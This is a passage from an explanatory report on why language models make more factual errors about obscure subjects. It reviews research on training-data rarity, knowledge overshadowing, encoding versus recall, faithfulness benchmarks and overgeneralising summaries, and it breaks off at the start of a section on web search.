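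Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum. An efficient algorithm can keep the error rate at or below the singleton rate plus 13/√N, a term that is small when N is large. For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate is therefore roughly the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The original theorem by Kalai and Vempala covers statements that a model produces without a prompt. Its simplest version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones from the bound on the error rate. For birthdays, this term is 300/364, or 0.82, so little or nothing of the bound remains. The bound works better for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

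The theorem does not explain every error about obscure subjects. Kalai and Vempala note that even an academic article nobody cites tends to appear several times online, in publication indexes and on its authors' web pages. Its title is therefore not a singleton, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent references. Linardon's results for GPT-4o need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

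### How a model can escape the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. It is also very badly calibrated, because such replies are rare in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Chatbots fall between this model and one that has had only its first round of training. Later training can teach them to decline questions, and it made GPT-4 less well calibrated. However, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests still rewards guessing.

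A model can also look things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for sums and declines everything else. It never guesses, so its error rate doesn't depend on the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in its training data.

Poor calibration does not by itself prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the term "innovation" for the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are a small minority and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly produce falsehoods, regardless of its calibration. More training data does not prevent this as long as the model keeps making statements it has not seen.

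Many facts are partly predictable, so it is a strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely. No rule gives the exact length of the Pequonnock River, but it crosses three towns in Connecticut, so it can't be 600 kilometres long. A model can use such clues to rule out most wrong answers and still get the length wrong.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied such partly predictable facts in materials science and genetics. They trained models on data with different shares of facts that appear only once, then asked for chemical formulas and DNA changes with particular properties. The correct answers came from data newer than the models' training data. Models trained on a higher share of once-seen facts consistently gave more correct answers.

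Their theory extends the original bound and links these successes to errors. If half of the plausible candidates are true, a model that proposes them should produce about one falsehood for every discovery. When more facts appear only once in the training data, models therefore make more guesses beyond that data, and the strength of the underlying pattern determines how many of those guesses are right. For birthdays, about 1 in 365 guesses is right.

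### Tests on small models

An experiment can show whether real training behaves as the proof assumes. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first used a very simple model that predicts each item in a list only from the item before it. They trained it on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and controlled how often records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the model's generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

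Errors rose only half as fast as the singleton share. This is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration also rose. But it means a singleton rate of 20% need not produce an error rate of 20%, even in a controlled experiment.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small, older language models on invented biographies. Again, the models produced fewer falsehoods when fewer biographies appeared only once. They also repeated some examples on purpose. In one model, T5-Small, giving 5% of the biographies ten times the weight near the end of training cut falsehoods by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

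The researchers chose the biographies at random, and the extra weight made the model more likely to return to what it had learned well, rather than teaching it rare facts. The benefit also depended on the model's design. In two versions of GPT-2, adding the weight late in training increased falsehoods, while adding it at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5. These experiments support the link between once-seen facts and errors, but they can't provide an error rate for a commercial model, because outsiders can't count what is in its training data.

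### Details from a better-known neighbour

The theorem concerns how often a model will be wrong, not which wrong answer it will give. The wrong answer is often true of something more famous, as when Llama 2 credited too many court opinions to Joseph Story.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines requests that combine several conditions. The researchers found that a model can answer based on the more common condition and ignore the rest, an effect they call knowledge overshadowing. When they asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In the training data, they counted 431 mentions on the male side and none on the female side. The count must have missed some, since the list also included Fei-Fei Li, a woman, but the imbalance was probably large.

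To isolate the effect, researchers trained models on invented facts. They paired questions that had similar wording but different answers, and made one kind of question 10 to 100 times as common as the other. They then measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it gave that answer to the common question. For questions about the location of an event, this relative rate for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) was 51% when the imbalance was 10 to 1 and 74% when it was 100 to 1. The training examples included the rare facts, so the errors were not simply due to missing information.

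In a later study, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, fitted a formula to this pattern:

R = α log(P/P₀)

R is the relative error rate from the earlier experiments, P is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because some models in the 2024 experiments had reached 100% when common examples outnumbered rare ones by 100 to 1.

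The error rate also rises as the wording a request shares with a more common one gets longer relative to the words that distinguish them. Only the word "singer" distinguishes "A famous singer in North Korea is" from a request about famous North Koreans in general, and a model answered with Kim Jong Un. When GPT-4o was asked briefly for the chance that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box would be alive, it correctly answered 0%. When a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as if the question were about the usual version of the puzzle.

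Overshadowing differs from rarity because it can affect a fairly common fact when a related fact is much more common. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. It named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. On this account, a moderately popular subject closely related to a famous one could be riskier than an obscure subject with a distinctive name.

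The role of model size is less clear. Larger models were more prone to overshadowing in these experiments, but larger BLOOM models answered more quiz questions correctly, and GPT-5 was more accurate than small models on obscure rivers. These findings may both be right, because a larger model can store more rare facts overall and still follow a dominant pattern more strongly when two requests differ by a single word. The controlled experiments tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

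Shared names create the same conditions. Of the eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia, the one that runs through the Grand Canyon is by far the most famous. When a user asks for a summary of the Colorado River in Argentina, only the country's name distinguishes it from the famous one. Readers would easily notice if the summary placed the Grand Canyon in Patagonia, but it would be harder to notice if it gave the wrong river's length or flow. Braslavski and colleagues did not measure how often models confuse rivers that share a name.

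If the formula carries over to namesakes, a fuller description should help. A request that mentions the Andes and the Atlantic as well as Argentina gives the model more words that don't fit the American river. None of these studies tested this with rivers, but Zhang and colleagues tried a related remedy inside the model. Their software compares the model's predictions with and without the neglected words, then favours the tokens that those words make more likely. On a test built from artificial facts, this raised the accuracy of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 22% to 50% without further training. Mistral had therefore stored at least some of the rarer facts that it normally failed to produce.

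## Is the knowledge missing, or stored but hard to recall?

When a model gets a fact about an obscure subject wrong, its parameters may not contain the fact at all, or the model may have stored it and failed to produce it, as Mistral did with some rare facts. Encoding refers to whether a model has stored a fact, and recall to whether it can produce the fact when asked. (This is not the recall measured for GPT-5.4's lists of facts.)

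*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a paper by researchers at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, introduces WikiProfile, a test of whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but can't recall it. The test has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. After testing 13 models, the researchers concluded that the strongest models store nearly all of the facts, including the rare ones, and that most of these models' errors are failures of recall.

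### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers gave each model the opening of the band's Wikipedia page, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. Chatbots do not always continue a text as expected, so in a second version they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. The models had to respond without reasoning first, which made it harder for them to work out the name from other facts.

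To test recall, the researchers removed the passage. They asked directly which bassist formed Love and Money with the members of Friends Again, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once conversationally. In two reverse questions, they asked which band Paterson formed with those musicians. The last four of the ten questions were multiple-choice versions of these four.

Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A model had to pass at least one of the two passage tests to count as encoding a fact, and all four recall questions to count as knowing it. The researchers ran the recall questions both with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer.

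Each fact falls into one of five profiles, based on the results. The table shows what each profile would mean for the Love and Money fact and how common it was across all facts. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller Google models, and the two versions here have 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Love and Money | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Finishes the passage and answers all four questions without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
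| Recall with thinking | Finishes the passage but needs reasoning to answer all four | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Finishes the passage but fails the questions even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Fails the passage and the questions | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Fails the passage but answers all four after reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

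GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%, yet without reasoning they knew only 62% and 72%.

Larger Gemma models store more facts and also seem to recall them better. The smallest directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest 47%. The researchers who tested them nevertheless conclude that a larger model does not necessarily get better at recalling what it has stored. Recall failures did grow as a share of all facts, but this was because the larger models had more stored facts to fail on.

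### Popular and rare facts

The researchers then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

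Gemini 3 Pro had failed to store five or six of every 100 rare facts, and had stored another 35 that it could not produce without reasoning. It had failed to store fewer than one of every 100 popular facts, and had stored about 15 that it could not produce without reasoning. Recall accounts for roughly four-fifths of the difference between rare and popular facts. With reasoning, the model recalled rare facts almost as well as popular ones without reasoning.

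But the scoring rules exaggerate the contrast. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact, while to count as knowing it, it must answer all four questions correctly, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. That is close to the rate expected if failures in the two directions were unrelated. If the same holds for Gemini 3 Pro, and the two directions are about equally hard, its 21-point gap would shrink to about 12 points when only one direction is tested.

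Encoding rates are near 100%, so the rates for popular and rare facts also can't differ much in absolute terms. However, rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing, but only 2.4 times as likely to be stored and not recalled. So rarity still affects storage a good deal, even though few of these facts are missing.

### How a model can memorise a text and fail to use it

A model can finish a passage about Bobby Paterson but can't say who he played with. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) produced the same effect under controlled conditions in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born in Princeton, New Jersey. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

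When the training data contained one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text but could answer almost none of the test questions. Neither a larger model nor longer training fixed this. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internals to find out why. Models trained on varied biographies of each person linked nearly all of the person's details to their name, while models trained on a single biography per person spread the details across the surrounding words, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve a birthplace. Including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others who had only one, which suggests that text about famous people can make facts about obscure ones easier to recall.

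Little-known subjects often lack this variety. For example, a fishing website copies the encyclopedia article on the Pequonnock, which gives a model another chance to memorise the article but probably does little to help it answer questions about the river. These experiments used models with well under a billion parameters, so they suggest a plausible cause of the recall gap in Gemini 3 Pro but don't prove it.

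However, WikiProfile found no significant difference, across 104 comparisons, between questions that kept Wikipedia's phrasing and conversational ones. Borrowing a few of the original words therefore does not seem to help much, whereas supplying the whole preceding passage does.

### Questions in the reverse direction

Recall also depends on the order in which the training text states a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences about fictitious celebrities. The sentences about one of them, Daphne Barrington, always gave her name before describing her as the director of the film "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a trained model was given such a description, it was no more likely to produce the matching name than a random word.

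More training data does not remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things get most of the mentions and most things are mentioned rarely. Even in trillions of tokens, a rare fact may appear in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, the second time backwards but with names left intact.

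In WikiProfile, GPT-5 scored 9 points lower on reverse questions than on direct ones. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better in the reverse direction. The researchers infer that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

Multiple choice may make recognition look better than it is. The question about which band Paterson formed with former members of Friends Again includes Friends Again among its three wrong options, which can be ruled out from the question alone. Even without such giveaways, picking the best of four options requires a weaker memory than producing a name.

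The reversal effect should matter less for summaries than for quizzes. A user who asks for a summary of the Pequonnock supplies the name and the model produces the details, which is the order in most of the text it learned from. The effect is more of a problem when someone describes a small river in Connecticut and asks for its name.

### Why reasoning helps

None of the WikiProfile facts takes several steps to work out, so it is not obvious why reasoning would help. The researchers consider three explanations. Reasoning might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them happens to be right. It might let the model derive the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

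For models trained to reason, they reject the first explanation because reasoning made correct answers more consistent. Their evidence for the third is that, with reasoning, these models correctly answered questions about 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, and no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as the researchers partly concede, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could derive it. The second explanation therefore predicts a similar difference.

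In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the causes more directly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on 1,000 hard factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content. Very long filler lowered accuracy again.

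Related facts also help. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from that reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly. When they supplied filler of similar length instead, it answered with the seventh king.

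This kind of help is risky because the related facts come from the same unreliable memory, and for an obscure river they are likely to be obscure too. When every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was correct, the final answer was right 41% of the time, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more errors in both the related facts and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same question.

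That may be one reason Claude Opus 4.6 stated more facts but was less precise when it reasoned for longer in *Beyond Questions*. Each WikiProfile question has one short answer, so the questions do not measure how many false details a model would add to a full summary.

### Recall that training can improve

If models store facts that they fail to produce, training should be able to improve recall without teaching them anything new. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics, which suggests that the models had not learned to reason well about what they remember. Training them on quiz questions improved recall further.

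In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to answer without reasoning, using only feedback on whether each answer was right. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training, and accuracy on three sets of factual questions still rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting scores. The original models could usually produce the newly correct answers too, but might need up to 256 attempts, so training had made these answers more likely.

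The same training brought no meaningful gain on a fourth set, SimpleQA, whose questions are especially hard. The models answered 4% to 5% correctly before and after training.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, taught models to state linking facts before answering, with a few related facts supplied as cues. This training, followed by further practice in reasoning, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, from 18% to only 21%. Small models probably lack many of these facts altogether, which is consistent with the encoding failures of the smaller Gemma models.

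### Does finishing a passage show that a fact is stored?

The WikiProfile passages typically run to about 100 words and may contain clues. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. For example, they would reject "South Africa" as the missing words in a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg. The smallest Gemma model's result provides another rough check. Given the same passages, it encoded only 14% of the facts, so clues that any fluent model could use cannot explain most of the successes.

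A larger model might still infer the right name by combining a passage's clues with other stored knowledge. Passages about events after the model's training data ends would help measure this, because the model could complete them only by inference or luck.

The choice of facts probably matters more than the clues. The researchers took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and looked for facts that models were likely to have stored, so that even small models would have something to recall. They also dropped any fact for which a web search turned up several possible answers. Their rare facts are therefore well-documented ones from less-visited pages. The 95% to 98% encoding rates do not apply to details further down a page, such as the founding year of a small town, and even less to subjects without a page.

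### Subjects outside Wikipedia

The results are consistent with the singleton-rate theorem, which concerns facts that never appeared in the training data. Wikipedia's opening paragraphs almost certainly did appear, often in several copies, so failures to recall them add to the errors the theorem predicts. The link that Kandpal and colleagues found between document counts and accuracy fits both accounts, since more documents give a model more chances to store a fact and usually more wordings from which to recall it.

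Evidence from less prominent subjects suggests that storage still limits what models know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models of a given size did no better than older ones. For computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the person's field and one genuine paper, system, affiliation or co-author. The paper cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

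The test did not measure encoding separately, so some of these failures may have been failures of recall. The link with model size doesn't distinguish between the two either, because the larger Gemma models were better at both encoding and recall.

Models store some material that Wikipedia lacks. Saeed and Razniewski found that 43% of the subjects on which GPT-5-mini wrote articles had no Wikipedia page. But in a later paper, they found no usable evidence on the vetted websites for 28% of those subjects, and some of the subjects may not exist. A fact's absence from an article also doesn't show that the model lacked it, since the model wrote each article only once.

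WikiProfile's method would be hard to apply to such subjects, because it needs a passage that was probably in the model's training data and an answer that researchers can verify. Their encoding rates are probably lower than the 94.5% for Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, but these studies do not show by how much. If a model gives the wrong length for a river with no Wikipedia page, longer reasoning may help it recall the right figure, or may only produce a more elaborate guess if it never stored that figure.

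## Does supplying the text remove the problem?

If a model hasn't stored a river's length or can't recall it, a user can supply a document that contains it. The model then has to find the figure and copy it, which is much easier. Models given a text invent far less, but they still leave out important facts and turn cautious findings into general claims. It is harder to establish whether they do this more for obscure subjects, because most tests don't sort their documents by popularity.

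### How faithfulness tests work

In a faithfulness test, a model receives a document and produces a summary or an answer, which is checked against the document alone. FACTS Grounding, the supplied-document test on the leaderboard by Cheng and colleagues, uses texts of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as finance, medicine and law. Google DeepMind (2024), which launched the test, reports that about 30% of the requests are to find and summarise information and 32% are to find facts.

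Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each answer against the document and fail it if any claim is unsupported. They also fail answers that avoid the request. For example, a model asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy could reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document would support that reply, but the user would learn almost nothing from it.

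In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. One unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, so far fewer than a quarter of GPT-5.2's claims may have lacked support. If every answer made 30 claims, and each had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, about 26% of answers would fail. The score therefore can't be compared directly with the factual precision of answers from memory.

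The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, and the published error rates imply that 68 were unfaithful. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 but also rejected 42 of the 252 faithful answers. GPT-5 caught 46 but rejected 69 faithful ones. On average, the two judges passed 70% of the sample, while the human raters passed 79%. A model's true score could therefore be several points higher than its published one, and small differences between models mean little.

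Vectara, which sells software for detecting such errors, runs another long-standing test. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles and asks for summaries no longer than a fifth of the original. Its software scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

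GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the top four models on FACTS Grounding, so the two tests rank models' faithfulness differently. One possible reason is that Vectara's rate counts only errors. A model can do well by writing a cautious summary that omits most of what matters, or by declining to summarise difficult articles, since Vectara reports refusals separately and leaves them out of the rate. Vectara's automatic scoring is also a weak point. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the company's researchers describe limitations in existing detection methods and propose a judge model guided by examples of human-marked errors, but the larger test still uses the company's original kind of detector.

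Neither test compares popular subjects with obscure ones, but Vectara found more errors in summaries of long or complex articles. Its example of a simple text is a news article about panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a manual page on how a processor's pins determine its startup order. Length and complexity could put niche subjects at a disadvantage even if rarity itself has no effect. A user who wants a text about the Yangtze can choose a short general article, while the best source on the Pequonnock is its long watershed plan.

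### From "was effective" to "is effective"

A summary can stay close to its source and still claim too much. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. Summaries from six of the models contained broad conclusions significantly more often than the original texts did.

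*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release about the study, gives a typical example in which "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective". The original sentence is about the patients in one trial, but the reworded one seems to apply to anyone who might take the treatment.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it used the present tense for a result, applied the result to a whole category without saying how many members it covered, or recommended an action. They checked whether summaries contained such conclusions more often than the originals. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and wrote that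 dulaglutide is an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease.

The researchers tried several prompts, including one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
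|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test this explanation. A simpler possibility is that the instruction doesn't mention scope, and a model can change "was" to "is" without altering any number or name. The press release suggests asking for results in the past tense, which addresses the fault more directly, but the study did not include that prompt.

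The figure of six models out of ten depends on a narrow statistical margin. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4.5 generalised in 41 of the 100 summaries and counts as one of the six, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 and does not. Only Claude 2, with 19, matched the original abstracts. Some of the paper's large multiples are easy to misread because they compare odds rather than frequencies. Llama 3.3's odds of generalising were 39 times those of the abstracts, but the table shows that it generalised about four and a half times as often as they did.

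The researchers also compared human summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Experts had written the human summaries for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for other experts. These did not generalise significantly more than the articles, but the odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times as high for the models as for the human writers. Journal Watch sets a high standard, and a university press office might have exaggerated more. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

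A generalised conclusion can still be true, since a treatment that worked in a trial may well work elsewhere. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the source and did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, so their rates should not be applied to models released in 2026.

They did not sort the texts by how well known their subjects were either. Even if models exaggerate equally often about every subject, the exaggeration does more harm when little else has been written. A reader who sees an inflated summary of one trial of a digital treatment for depression can compare it with many others. For body dysmorphic disorder, the reader may never learn much about the evidence beyond one inflated sentence.

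### Summaries of council meetings

Local government meetings are a good test of how AI tools summarize obscure material, because a model is unlikely to have learned much about any particular meeting in training. For the Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), the reporter Hilke Schellmann and a team of academics and journalists gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro transcripts and minutes from meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. They asked for summaries of about 200 and 500 words, ran each request five times, and compared the results with summaries written by people.

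Every tool except Gemini 2.5 Pro produced short summaries that were better than the human ones, with more facts and almost nothing invented. The plainest request, for "a short summary of this document", gave the most accurate results overall.

The long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more invented details than the short summaries. The human writers spent three to four hours on each version, while the tools took about a minute. Losing half the facts is too much to explain by taste alone, although other careful writers might have chosen different facts, and a missing fact is not necessarily a serious omission. A reader who had not attended the meeting would have no way to notice the loss.

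ChatGPT-4o was the most reliable tool, and consistently got less than 1% of facts wrong. In a separate study, which measured generalisation rather than factual errors, it generalised in 65 of 100 summaries of medical abstracts. These results are compatible because a summary can report every figure from a drug trial correctly and still exaggerate what the trial found. The result of a drug trial is also easier to generalise than a council's vote to approve a budget.

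These results suggest that a model can summarise an obscure event without inventing much, provided it has the record. They don't show whether it would have done better with a famous one, because CJR's test included no well-known meetings, such as sessions of Congress, for comparison.

### Putting supplied facts into words

Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, directly compared rare and well-known subjects. They gave models small sets of three-part facts from Wikidata, such as "Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing", and asked for a short description in English, Spanish or Italian. The request contained all the facts, so the models did not need to remember anything.

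The researchers classed a subject as rare if it had relatively few statements in Wikidata and a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages. Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, was one of the rare subjects, and London and Google were among the well-known ones. Volunteers wrote reference descriptions for about 600 sets of facts, and software translated the descriptions into the other two languages.

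The main measure, BERTScore, uses another language model to estimate how closely a description matches the reference in meaning. Higher scores are better. The table gives the scores for the larger model in each of three families, first on rare subjects and then on well-known ones.

| Model | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.45 |
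| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.46 |

In English, Gemma, Llama and Qwen all scored slightly lower on rare subjects, and the differences were statistically significant. In the other languages, the differences were smaller and mostly within the range of chance. Draetta and colleagues' figures show a tie for Gemma in Italian and a slightly higher score on rare subjects for Llama, although they write that well-known subjects scored higher in every case. Language mattered more than rarity for Llama and Qwen, which scored much lower in Italian than in English on both well-known and rare subjects.

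Measures that count words shared with the reference gave a different result. In English there was almost no gap, and in Italian, Llama and Gemma scored significantly higher on rare subjects. The researchers suggest that models add more of their own material when they describe well-known subjects, so their wording differs more from the reference. In one case, the supplied facts were that Karl Marx was stateless and that his wife was Jenny von Westphalen. A model wrote in Italian that Marx was apathetic about citizenship and preferred to remain stateless, neither of which was in the supplied facts.

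The study also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. Llama and Qwen had higher perplexity for rare subjects, which the researchers interpret as greater uncertainty, while Gemma had lower perplexity for them. High perplexity does not necessarily mean the model made an error, because an unfamiliar name is hard to predict even when the model copies it correctly.

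None of these measures checks whether a description is true to the supplied facts. A gap of 0.04 in BERTScore could come from a few wrong details or from many harmless differences in wording. Still, the gap is small beside the loss when models write from memory. In Braslavski and colleagues' test, a Llama model of the same size lost more than half of its factual precision between the most and least popular rivers. The two scores measure different things and can't be compared directly, but a loss that large would be hard to miss in the descriptions.

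The task is also much easier than summarising a report, because the model gets only a few facts and doesn't have to leave any out. Choosing what to omit may depend on what the model learned in training. A model trained on thousands of texts about the Yangtze has some basis for treating the Three Gorges Dam as important, even if a document mentions it only in passing. For the Pequonnock, it has to rely on cues in the document, such as how much space a point gets or whether it appears in the introduction. If this matters, obscure subjects would suffer more omissions in long summaries, where the tools in CJR's test did worst. TailNLG can't reveal such an effect because its sets of facts are short.

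### When memory competes with the document

A model given a document still draws on what it learned in training, which sometimes conflicts with the document. In a simple example, GPT-4o got the Schrödinger's cat question wrong because it followed the familiar puzzle instead of the question's wording.

This kind of error should be more common with famous subjects, because the model has learned strong associations about them that can override the document. It has probably learned little about the length of the Pequonnock, so it should readily use the figure in the document. The Marx example is consistent with this, as is the suggestion that models add more to descriptions of well-known subjects, but neither directly tests what happens when a document contradicts what the model learned. An obscure subject that closely resembles a famous one would be an exception, because the model might use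 facts about the famous one instead.

The prompts in FACTS Grounding and Vectara's test include an instruction to use only the supplied text. Someone who pastes in a report and asks for a summary may not think to include one. In ordinary use, models may therefore add more from memory than scores on these tests suggest. Some additions will be true and even useful, such as a date missing from the report. But the reader can't tell which statements came from the report without checking it, and an addition about an obscure subject is more likely to be wrong.

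A model can also use its stored knowledge to correct a bad source. If a user supplies the Wikidata entry with the wrong length for the Chicago River, a model trained on the right length might replace the figure or point out the mistake. A faithfulness test could mark the replacement as an error, even though it helps the reader. The same model would probably copy the online encyclopedia's false figure for the Pequonnock's drainage area, because it has no better figure stored.

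For a short, clear and accurate text, the gap between popular and niche subjects therefore seems small, at least for the modest-sized models in TailNLG. The gap may be larger for long or technical documents, where models leave more out. However, neither the faithfulness tests nor CJR's comparison separates the effect of rarity from the effects of length and difficulty. The summary also depends on the quality of the supplied text, and on a niche subject neither the model nor the reader is likely to have the background knowledge to catch its mistakes.

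## Does web search close the gap?

A chatbot with web search can look for the Pequonnock River's watershed plan, which someone asking about the river is unlikely to have. Search helps most with little-known subjects, because a model's recall is weakest there. It does not close the gap, because obscure subjects are also harder to search for. Researchers who sorted the remaining errors attributed most of them to the search missing the right page, and few to the model misreading it.

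### From a question to a cited answer

The system first turns the user's request into one or more search queries. A good query about the Pequonnock River depends on that unusual name, and a model that changed it to "Pequannock" would get pages about the wrong river. The language of the query also matters, because the best pages about a small place are often in the local language.

The search engine then looks through its index, the collection of pages it has already gathered. Some pages about niche subjects never enter the index, and some publishers block AI companies' software from reading their pages.

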